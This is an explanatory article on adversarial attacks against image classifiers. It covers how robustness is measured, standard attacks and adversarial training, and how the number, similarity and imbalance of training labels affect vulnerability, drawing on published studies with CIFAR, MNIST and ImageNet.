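# How a classifier's training labels and training data affect its vulnerability to adversarial attack

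## What an adversarial attack on a classifier is and how vulnerability is measured

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a list, such as *cat*, *dog* or *truck* for a photograph. An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a wrong label even though the correct label has not changed. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. A neural network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after they added a faint pattern of noise.

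Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to construct them for neural networks (US National Institute of Standards and Technology [NIST], 2025). Researchers have since found the same weakness in malware detectors, phishing detectors and face recognition systems.

The size of the smallest input change that causes an error varies a great deal between classifiers. It depends partly on the network's design and training method. It also depends on how many labels the training set has, how finely they divide the inputs, and how the inputs are distributed and how varied they are. Claims about any of these influences rely on some measure of vulnerability, and the usual measures are easy to misread.

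### Scores and decision regions

A classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for every label $k$ in its label set, the list of answers it can give, and returns the label with the highest score:

$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

For images, $x$ is the list of pixel values. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values (three colours per pixel), so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The points to which the classifier gives the same label make up that label's decision region, and an attack moves a point across the edge of its region.

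The geometry is simplest when the scores are linear, $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, where $w_k$ is a list of weights and $b_k$ a constant. The points at which two labels tie then form a flat surface, and each decision region is a polyhedron with at most one face per rival label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used this to calculate how far an image with label $y$ lies from the surface where a rival $k$ overtakes it:

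$$d_k(x) = \frac{f_y(x) - f_k(x)}{\lVert w_y - w_k \rVert_2}$$

The numerator is the amount by which the current label's score exceeds the competing label's. The denominator is the rate at which that difference shrinks when the image moves in the direction that reduces it fastest. The distance to the nearest face is the size of the smallest change that alters the label. Neural networks have regions with curved boundaries, so the DeepFool algorithm approximates the scores with linear functions at the current point, moves to the nearest face of the resulting polyhedron, and repeats until the label changes.

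### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Write $y$ for the true label and $\delta$ for the change to the image. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, and the attacker's problem is

$$\min_\delta \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+\delta) \neq y$$

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose, that is, if $\hat{k}(x+\delta) = t$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that an untargeted attack amounts to running a targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original input. The size of the untargeted perturbation is therefore the minimum over all wrong labels, which is the most direct way the labels affect the attacker's task.

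The size of the change, $\lVert \delta \rVert$, depends on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change. Most evaluations fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make, and test whether an attack succeeds within it. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, lets the attacker shift one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over two brightness steps each.

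A budget is meant to keep the true label the same, but it does so imperfectly. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the norms used to set budgets measures human perception perfectly. Large budgets can fail completely, since an attacker who may shift every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions of an adversarial example in the literature. They require the classifier's label for the altered input to differ from its label for the original, from the true label of the altered input, or from the true label of the original. These definitions nearly always agree when the classifier is accurate and the change is small enough to leave the true label alone.

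### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier with three labels gives a photograph of a cat a score of 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck. The weight vectors for cat and dog are a distance of 2 apart, and those for cat and truck are a distance of 4 apart.

| Rival label | Cat's lead | Length of weight difference | Distance at which the rival overtakes cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
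| Truck | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The untargeted attack needs a perturbation of size 0.5, because dog is the nearest wrong answer. A targeted attack towards truck needs at least 1, and possibly more, since truck's score must exceed dog's as well as cat's. How much more depends on the angle between the direction that favours dog over cat and the direction that favours truck over cat. If the two are at right angles, dog's score is still 1 below cat's when truck's score reaches cat's, so the targeted attack needs exactly 1. If they coincide, dog takes the lead at 0.5 and truck does not overtake it until 1.5.

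Now take the right-angle case and delete dog from the label set, leaving the other scores alone. The photograph is the same, and so are the weights for cat and truck, but the untargeted attack now costs 1 instead of 0.5. Merging dog and cat into a single label, *pet*, has the same effect, because a move from cat to dog no longer counts as an error. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.75 would defeat the three-label classifier on this photograph and fail against either of the two-label versions. (This is arithmetic on fixed scores. Retraining on the new labels would change the weights too, and the cost could then go either way.)

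For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the calculation is the same except that one divides the lead by the sum of the absolute weight differences instead of by their length. If the cat–dog difference of length 2 spreads evenly over 3,072 pixel values, that sum is about 111, and dog overtakes cat once every value has shifted by 1/111, or 2.3 brightness steps. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that adversarial examples in general arise because the effects of such small changes on the score add up over thousands of values. Even a linear model is therefore vulnerable to changes with a fixed limit per pixel value if its inputs have enough dimensions.

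### Four image datasets

Much of the evidence comes from four public collections of labelled images:

- **MNIST**, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe, holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, centred and scaled to one size, with ten labels.
- **CIFAR-10**, from Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them cat, dog and truck.
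- **CIFAR-100** has the same number and size of photographs but 100 fine labels, which its makers also group into 20 coarse ones, so that *maple* and *oak* both fall under *trees*.
- **ImageNet**, in the version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, document, has 1,281,167 training photographs and 1,000 labels, of which 120 are breeds of dog.

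### How attackers search and how defenders train

No formula gives the exact distance to a wrong label for a deep network, so attackers search for it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark attack. It works on the loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the true label. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, and shifts every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest point inside, and then repeats the whole step:

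$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\Pi$ moves the input back into the budget. A targeted version lowers the loss for the chosen label instead. The fast gradient sign method, an earlier attack from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, takes one step of the full size $\varepsilon$. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

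Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. During training, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on each batch of images and then adjusts the network to give the altered images their correct labels. Formally, training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of the worst loss available to the attacker:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

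Adversarial training requires a network with spare capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned nothing and gave every image the same label. Training against the one-step attack at large budgets produced networks with no resistance to PGD. The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models with normally trained ones of the same or a closely related design and found average losses between 3.5 percentage points (CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5) and 17.5 (CIFAR-100).

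Measured vulnerability also depends on what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the architecture and the training data. Such an attacker can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and see either the scores or only the final label. Recent query methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build a surrogate model and attack that, because images altered to fool the surrogate may also fool the target, which is called transfer. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD. Accuracy fell to 50.0% with white-box access, to 64.2% when the altered images came from an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% when they came from a copy without adversarial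 training. Evaluators usually report the white-box figure because it is closest to the worst case.

### Measures of vulnerability

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate, in the definition that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use, is the share of those correctly labelled images that an attack turns into errors. Images that were wrong from the start do not count towards it. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, and it follows from the other two:

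$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

Mądry's CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack therefore succeeded on about 47.5% of the images the network classified correctly before the attack.

Minimum distortion is the smallest change that makes an attack on a given image succeed, so it doesn't require a fixed budget. For the untargeted attack on the cat above, it is 0.5. Researchers summarise it over a test set as an average or as the distortion that suffices for 90% of the images. Robust accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and whose minimum distortion exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the full set of distortions gives more information than robust accuracy at a single budget. Papers differ on how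 they treat images that the classifier already gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner give them a distortion of zero, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure the distance to any change in the classifier's answer, whether or not the answer is right.

Testing with a weak attack overstates both robust accuracy and minimum distortion, because a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, seemed to cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks that succeeded every time. The public leaderboard RobustBench now tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, so entries face the same attacks and are less likely to look robust only because the attack was weak.

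### Why robust accuracy alone does not rank two models

Bunzel lists the most robust model in each of four RobustBench categories. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Dataset and budget | Labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 10 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 10 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 8.6% |
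| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 100 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 1,000 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21.2% |

The ImageNet attacker has half the $\ell_\infty$ budget of the CIFAR-100 attacker, and the photographs are different, so the higher robust accuracy on ImageNet doesn't show that a thousand labels are safer than a hundred.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a better comparison because the image size and attack budget are the same. Robust accuracy differs by about 30 points between them, and clean accuracy accounts for roughly half of that gap. If attacks succeeded only as often on the CIFAR-100 model as on the CIFAR-10 model, its robust accuracy would be about 60%, still 15 points behind. The rest of the gap reflects more successful attacks, but it can't all be safely attributed to the number of labels, because CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per label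 (500 against 5,000). The label set also affects what counts as a successful attack. With a budget of 0.75, the attack on the cat photograph succeeded under three labels and failed under two, although the scores for cat and truck were the same in both cases.

Two models can have the same robust accuracy even when one is much more vulnerable to attack, because their clean accuracy differs. A model with 95% clean accuracy that loses 40% of its correct answers under attack has a robust accuracy of 57%. A model with 60% clean accuracy that loses only 5% of its correct answers also has a robust accuracy of 57%. The second model is much less accurate on clean inputs, but the inputs it classifies correctly are much harder to attack.

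Budgets under different norms can't be compared directly either. Shifting every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 moves it an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.7, more than three times the 0.5 that the $\ell_2$ category allows. This helps to explain why that category has the highest robust accuracy in the table. Even within one norm, testing at a single budget can be misleading. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 resisted attacks well up to that budget but lost accuracy sharply just beyond it, so another network that was less accurate under attack at 0.3 could be more accurate at 0.35.

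A robust accuracy of 100% is also unrealistic. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) cites a CIFAR-10 model that reached 74% with 300 million generated training images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The trend fitted to such models levels off near 90%, and reaching that plateau would take around $10^{30}$ operations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes part of the shortfall to invalid adversarial images that also fool people. The perturbation budget for these images was too large to guarantee that the true label stayed the same, so the measure counts mistakes that a person would also make as the classifier's errors.

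Measuring minimum distortion avoids having to choose a budget, but it does not isolate the effect of labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average $\ell_2$ change that DeepFool needed, as a fraction of the image's $\ell_2$ norm. It was 0.2 for a small convolutional network on MNIST, 0.023 for a network on CIFAR-10 and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. The ImageNet classifier, with a thousand labels, is the most fragile by far, but the number of labels cannot be the whole explanation, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten labels and their figures differ almost ninefold.

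## How the number and size of classes change the attacker's task

Deleting *dog* in the worked example made the untargeted attack twice as hard, but retraining on a new label set can give the decision regions almost any shape. Some limits hold regardless of shape, because all the regions share one input space and so must be smaller on average when there are more of them.

### A limit for every classifier

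Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved one such limit. They assume that a generator $g$ makes each image from a list $z$ of $d$ random numbers, the latent vector, which it draws from the standard normal distribution. The generator must also be smooth, so that nearby latent vectors give nearby images. Formally, an increasing function $\omega$, the modulus of continuity, limits how far apart two images can be:

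$$\lVert g(z) - g(z') \rVert \le \omega(\lVert z - z' \rVert_2)$$

A classifier that divides the images into decision regions also divides the latent vectors. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how much of any such region's probability can lie far from its edge. If a set $A$ of latent vectors has probability $\Phi(a)$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $a$, then the set of all points within a distance $t$ of $A$ has probability at least $\Phi(a+t)$. Half-spaces, which have a single flat edge, grow the least.

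To apply this to label $i$, let $A$ contain every latent vector that receives some other label. If the classifier gives label $i$ to a share $p_i$ of the images, $A$ has probability $1-p_i$, so $a_i = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$. Enlarging $A$ by $t$ takes in the part of region $i$ that lies within $t$ of a different label, and the probability of that part is at least $\Phi(a_i+t) - \Phi(a_i)$. By the smoothness assumption, a latent step of length $t$ moves the image by at most $\omega(t)$. Adding up the $K$ labels gives

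$$P(r(x) \le \eta) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ \Phi\left(a_i + \omega^{-1}(\eta)\right) - \Phi(a_i) \right]$$

where $r(x)$ is the distance from image $x$ to the nearest image from the generator that the classifier labels differently. An attacker who may also use images that the generator cannot produce will need a change at most as large, so the limit covers that attacker too.

The simplest case is the identity modulus, $\omega(t) = t$, with $\eta = 1$. A latent vector of 100 numbers has a typical length of about 10, so $\eta = 1$ is a change of about a tenth of an image's size on the same scale. With two equally common labels, $a_i = 0$ and each label contributes $\Phi(1) - \Phi(0) = 0.341$, for a total of 68%. With ten, $a_i = 1.28$ and each contributes 0.0887, for a total of 89%. The last column of the table uses a companion bound from the same paper on the average distance to another label.

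| Equally common labels | Images within distance 1 of another label | Average distance to another label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 68% | at most 0.80 |
| 10 | at least 89% | at most 0.47 |
| 100 | at least 96% | at most 0.34 |
| 1,000 | at least 98% | at most 0.28 |

Adding labels lowers the upper bound on the average distance, but the effect weakens quickly. Going from 2 labels to 10 lowers the bound by about 41%, and lowering it by another 41% takes a hundredfold increase, from 10 to 1,000. Fawzi and colleagues note that earlier bounds had instead implied a lower chance of fooling a classifier with more labels.

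Each term in the sum depends only on the size of its own region, and dividing it by $p_i$ gives the exposed fraction of that class. For a class that holds a tenth of the data, at least 89% lies within distance 1 of another label, whether the rest of the data carries one label or nine. For a class that holds nine tenths, the minimum is only 32%. A two-label classifier with this 90/10 split has a guaranteed exposure of 38% overall, compared with 68% for an even split. The number of labels matters in this theorem only because more labels make for smaller regions. Merging all the other classes into one therefore does not reduce the guaranteed exposure of a rare class whose members an attacker wants to disguise.

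The theorem is less informative about real images than its generality suggests. It covers every change in the classifier's answer, including correct ones, so it applies even to a perfect classifier, whose answer changes because the nearby image belongs to another class. Fawzi and colleagues point out that it would apply to human vision too, so if people resist all small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions. The theorem also implies nothing about small changes if wide gaps separate the classes, because $\omega$ must then be large even for tiny latent steps. A separate generator for each class would have this effect. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues object that natural image classes are too strongly localised to meet the assumptions of this general kind of inevitability proof.

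Existing networks are also far more fragile than the limit requires. For a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the theorem implied that an attacker could fool any classifier on a quarter of the images with changes of at most 10% of the average image's norm. Fawzi and colleagues found that changes of 0.02% were enough for a normally trained network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The arrangement of the class regions may explain more of this fragility than their number. If two labels alternate through a 100-dimensional latent space like the squares of a checkerboard, at least 63% of the images lie within 0.01 of the other label, compared with 0.8% if a single flat boundary divides the space through the middle.

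### Experiments that vary the number of labels

Three studies from 2019 and 2020 tested how the number of labels affects trained networks. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) used subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has 73,257 training photographs of house numbers. They started with the first labels in each dataset and added the others one at a time. The networks had no adversarial training. Sun and colleagues attacked them with four methods, including PGD, and measured the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after the attack. This share fell on all three datasets as the number of labels grew, though with some random variation.

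Counting only correctly classified images removes most of the influence of clean accuracy. The amount of training data is a more serious problem, because adding labels also added images. In other experiments in the same paper, enlarging the training set at first made networks easier to attack, and made them harder to attack only once the set was large enough. The extra images could therefore have caused part of the decline.

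Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, separated the effect of the number of classes from that of the amount of training data. They trained two series of nine networks on MNIST, starting with the digits 0 and 1 and adding one digit at a time up to all ten. The first series used every available image, so the number per digit stayed at about 6,000 while the total grew. The second fixed the total at 10,000, so the number per digit fell from 5,000 with two digits to 1,000 with ten. Accuracy under attack fell in both series as digits were added, so neither the total number of images nor the number per digit can fully explain the drop. Clean accuracy can't either, since it is similar on MNIST however many digits the network learns. Li and colleagues used only the one-step fast gradient sign method, because a strong attack might have hidden the differences.

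Both studies added labels in a fixed order, which matters because the labels became more similar as their number grew. On MNIST, the last digit added is 9, which looks like both 4 and 7. On CIFAR-10, the first two labels are airplane and automobile, and the next six are all animals.

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, used 20 random orderings of the CIFAR-10 classes. For each ordering, they trained nine networks on the same images. The first network learned all ten labels. For the others, they merged more and more classes into a single label, OTHER, until only one class remained separate. They trained all the networks adversarially with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. For every network, an attack succeeded only if it moved an image into or out of the one class that always stayed separate. Changing a prediction from dog to deer, for example, did not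 count unless one of them was that class.

Qian and colleagues found that reducing the labels from ten to six made little difference to robust accuracy, but reducing them to four or two clearly raised it. The networks with fewer labels were more robust even where their clean accuracy was slightly lower, so clean accuracy does not explain the gain. When the researchers repeated the experiment without adversarial training, the ten-label networks were slightly better on clean images.

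The attacker had the same targets in every case, so the gain must come from training. One plausible reason is that a ten-label network uses some of its capacity to resist attacks that don't count in the test, such as those between dog and deer, while a two-label network trains only for the tested task. The result may also depend on how the labels are merged. *Feature Averaging* (2024) reports that ten-label training gave more robust models than two-label training when each of the two labels covered five classes.

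Qian and colleagues then built a ten-label classifier from ten two-label networks, each separating one class from the rest. The classifier outputs the class whose network gives the highest score. Against 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 61.5% to 63.5% for ResNet-18 and from 47.4% to 55.4% for a small convolutional network. The combined classifier is ten times as large, but size alone does not seem to explain the gain, since a single ResNet-50 did no better than a single ResNet-18, which is smaller.

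None of these experiments on the number of labels used AutoAttack or went beyond ten labels. Comparing CIFAR-10 with datasets that have a hundred or a thousand labels also changes the training data, which Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, identify as the main factor in robust performance. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) offers a more specific reason why large label sets should be fragile. The usual final layer of a network compares an image's feature vector with one reference vector per label. With many labels and many features, the image's vector is nearly at right angles to almost all of the reference vectors, and a small change can shift the scores of many unrelated labels at once. A replacement layer that measures distance instead improved every model tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Those tests compared the two layers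 but did not vary the number of labels on the same images, so they give stronger evidence that the replacement helps than that the explanation is correct.

Class similarity also has a large effect when the number of labels stays the same. Li and colleagues built three datasets with 11 classes each and 1,000 training images per class:

- In the first, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs, so images in different classes could be nearly identical.
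- The second used 11 ordinary ImageNet categories.
- The third consisted of random noise in 11 separate brightness bands.

The styles were the easiest to attack and the brightness bands the hardest, which matches the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them. The three datasets differ in many other ways, but letting the bands overlap changed little except the separation between classes, and it made them easier to attack.

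### The best possible classifier for a dataset

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate how much of the attacker's success is unavoidable for a given set of labelled images. The attacker can move each image anywhere within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it. If the ball around a cat image overlaps the ball around a dog image, the attacker can move both images to the same point, and no classifier can label both correctly. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the balls overlap when the two images are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart.

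The conflict hypergraph is a record of these overlaps. It has a node for every image and a link, or hyperedge, for every set of differently labelled images whose balls all share a point. Let $q_v$ be the probability that the classifier labels image $v$ correctly under the worst attack (it may choose its answers at random), and let $p_v$ be the weight of that image in the dataset. The probabilities of all the answers at a shared point add up to 1, so the best robust accuracy is the solution of a linear program:

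$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_v \ge 0, \quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \ \text{ for every hyperedge } e$$

Suppose three equally common images have different labels. If the balls of allowed perturbations around every two images overlap, but no point lies in all three balls, the classifier can choose at random between the two labels in each overlap and get each image right half the time under attack. If all three balls share a point, the probabilities the classifier gives the three labels there must add up to 1, so the best robust accuracy falls to a third. Such three-way conflicts cannot occur with only two labels.

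Some effects of the label set follow from the definition. Splitting a label in two on the same images can only add hyperedges, so the best achievable robust accuracy stays the same or falls, while merging labels removes hyperedges, so it stays the same or rises. A new class with its own images adds hyperedges if some of those images lie close to existing ones. If none do, the share of unavoidable errors goes down because the dataset is larger.

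Three-way conflicts hardly matter in practice, although they could in principle make large label sets much worse than small ones. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, six times the usual 0.5, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way conflicts, but including them did not change the calculated limit. They saw the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-100, although the calculation is too slow to settle the matter at large budgets.

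A few pairs of labels account for most of the unavoidable errors. On MNIST these are 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. On CIFAR-10 they are bird and deer, followed by bird and frog, and frog and deer. With the number of classes fixed at three, the unavoidable error rose more slowly with the attacker's budget when the classes were less similar.

However, the attacker does benefit from being able to choose among labels. Dai and colleagues also calculated a limit for a weaker attacker, who must pick the rival label before seeing the image. This limit was much lower than the one for an attacker who sees the image first. Images of the same class have different nearest rival labels, and a longer label list gives the attacker more rivals to choose from.

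At realistic attack budgets, the unavoidable error is close to zero. On average, a CIFAR-10 image is between 8.2 and 10.9 away from the nearest image with a different label, depending on the class, so an attacker who can move each image by at most 0.5 can almost never turn two images with different labels into the same image. For the digits 1, 4 and 7, with 1,000 images of each, the unavoidable error is 0.2% at a budget of 2, 8.8% at 3 and 41% at 4.

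Trained networks do far worse than the ideal classifier. Dai and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, bird and ship) and attacked it on its own training images. At a budget where the best possible error is near zero, it misclassified almost 60% of them, compared with 67% for random guessing. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget. The gap between trained and ideal classifiers was much wider than earlier work had found with two labels, which suggests that current methods have more trouble fitting data with more classes. This comparison is between separate studies, so it is weaker evidence than Qian and colleagues' controlled experiment, but both suggest that extra labels harm robustness mainly by making training harder.

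These limits describe a fixed set of images, and more images mean more overlaps. For the same three digits at a budget of 3, the lowest possible error rises from 8.8% to 11.0% when the calculation includes the whole training set. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) study how such estimates behave as the sample grows, using a related model that penalizes the attacker for moving each input. They prove central limit theorems, which describe the random error in the estimates, under a uniqueness condition that they have established only for two classes.

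### Unequal robustness between equally common classes

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Tian, Kuang and colleagues measured each class's robust accuracy on six datasets in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021). The gap between the strongest and weakest class was 6 percentage points on MNIST and reached 40 to 50 points on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Among 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, it was as large as 80 points. *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure these differences without running attacks, cites other work that found gaps of more than 30 points.

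The following figures are for one CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original and the altered image. The attack is a version of PGD that Tian and colleagues designed to be more effective against weak classes.

| Vehicles | Robust accuracy | Animals | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 80.0% | Horse | 66.0% |
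| Ship | 70.8% | Frog | 56.0% |
| Airplane | 66.8% | Dog | 43.0% |
| Truck | 64.9% | Bird | 36.7% |
| | | Deer | 35.6% |
| | | Cat | 26.2% |

Every class has 5,000 training images, so the number of examples can't explain these differences. Clean accuracy explains only a small part of them. The network labels 71.0% of unaltered cats correctly, so the attack succeeds on 63% of those. For automobiles, the success rate cannot exceed 20%, even if the network labels every unaltered automobile correctly.

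Similarity between classes explains more, provided it is similarity in the features the network learns. The network mostly mislabels attacked images as a related class, such as cat as dog or automobile as truck. Of the 738 test cats it mislabelled under attack, it labelled 641 as other animals and 97 as vehicles. Yet cat and dog are not among the pairs with the most unavoidable conflicts in Dai and colleagues' calculation. In pixel values, cats are further from their nearest rivals than frogs are, but frogs are more than twice as robust. The weakness of the cat class must therefore come largely from the learned features.

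Tian and colleagues also removed all the dogs from the training data and trained a new network. Under attack, the original network had classified 200 of the 1,000 cats in the test set as dogs. The new network classified 119 of those 200 correctly under attack, but gave the other 81 another wrong label. Reducing the TRADES penalty for dogs only, a milder intervention, raised the robust accuracy of cats from 26.2% to 33.6% but lowered that of dogs from 43.0% to 34.1%.

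Later methods aim for a better trade-off between classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports large gains for cat and deer, with slight losses for some strong classes. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) uses the robust confusion matrix, which shows how the network labels attacked images of each class. It derives a bound on the worst class's error from this matrix and trains the network to reduce that bound.

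The class whose images are easiest to attack may differ from the class that is easiest to use as the target label. In *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, Medi, Grabinski and Keuper compared several robust CIFAR-10 models and found that under an untargeted attack, accuracy fell most for deer, while the most common wrong answer was cat. A targeted attack on one of the models also succeeded more often when the target was cat than when it was deer. Medi and colleagues suggest that cats vary so much in appearance that their decision region borders most of the others. If so, an attacker who can choose any target should pick a class whose images vary widely, regardless of how robust that class is.

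### Rare classes

Many real datasets are long-tailed, meaning a few head classes have most of the examples and many tail classes have very few. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues implies that a tail class, because its label is rare, has a small and exposed region even if the developer has unlimited data. Separately, the network has few training examples of a tail class from which to learn robust features.

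A common correction, balanced softmax, deals only with the first problem. During training it adds $\tau \log n_i$ to the score of class $i$, where $n_i$ is the number of examples in the class and $\tau$ is a constant. Head classes get a larger bonus, so the network must learn higher scores for tail classes to compensate. When the developer removes the bonus after training, the tail classes keep their higher scores, which makes their regions larger. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) concludes that this is not enough to make tail classes robust, as expected if a shortage of examples also makes them vulnerable.

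Overall robust accuracy can hide low robustness on small classes. Suppose 90% of the test images belong to a head class with 60% robust accuracy, and the rest belong to a tail class with 10% robust accuracy. Overall robust accuracy is 55%, but the average of the two classes is 35%. *TAET* (2025) argues for reporting the average across classes, called balanced robustness, and finds that adversarial training on long-tailed data improves accuracy more than robustness.

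Researchers disagree about how adversarial training affects class imbalance. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, warn that the attack step during training may amplify the bias towards head classes. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) disputes the common assumption that adversarial examples inherit the original data's imbalance, and argues that well-chosen perturbations can reduce it. Its method adjusts the perturbation for each class during training, and the gains are largest for tail classes. Both positions could be right if the effect depends on how the developer sets the size of the perturbations.

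Zhao and colleagues also criticise earlier methods for treating each class in isolation. Their method regularly attacks the network during training, records which class the network assigns to each altered image, and widens the margin at the boundaries where most errors occur. It outperformed existing methods in their tests on long-tailed data. This suggests that a class's size only partly predicts its vulnerability, and that developers also need to know which classes it is confused with.

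## Coarse, fine and wrong labels on the same images

Many applications need only a coarse answer, such as whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle, although the training images carry finer labels such as *cat*, *dog* and *truck*. The developer can train a network on the coarse labels, or train it on the fine ones and merge its answers into coarse ones afterwards. Both networks learn from the same images and answer the same question, so any difference in robustness must come from what they learned. Qian and colleagues found that the network trained on coarse labels was more robust. Other experiments have found the opposite, and a theory explains why.

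### Merging the answers after training

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100. They trained one ResNet-50 on the 20 coarse labels and another on the 100 fine labels. To get a coarse answer from the second network, which they called Fine2Coarse, they added up the fine scores within each coarse class. Gradients pass through this addition, so PGD can attack the coarse answer directly. Fine2Coarse made fewer errors under attack than the network trained on coarse labels at every perturbation size they tried.

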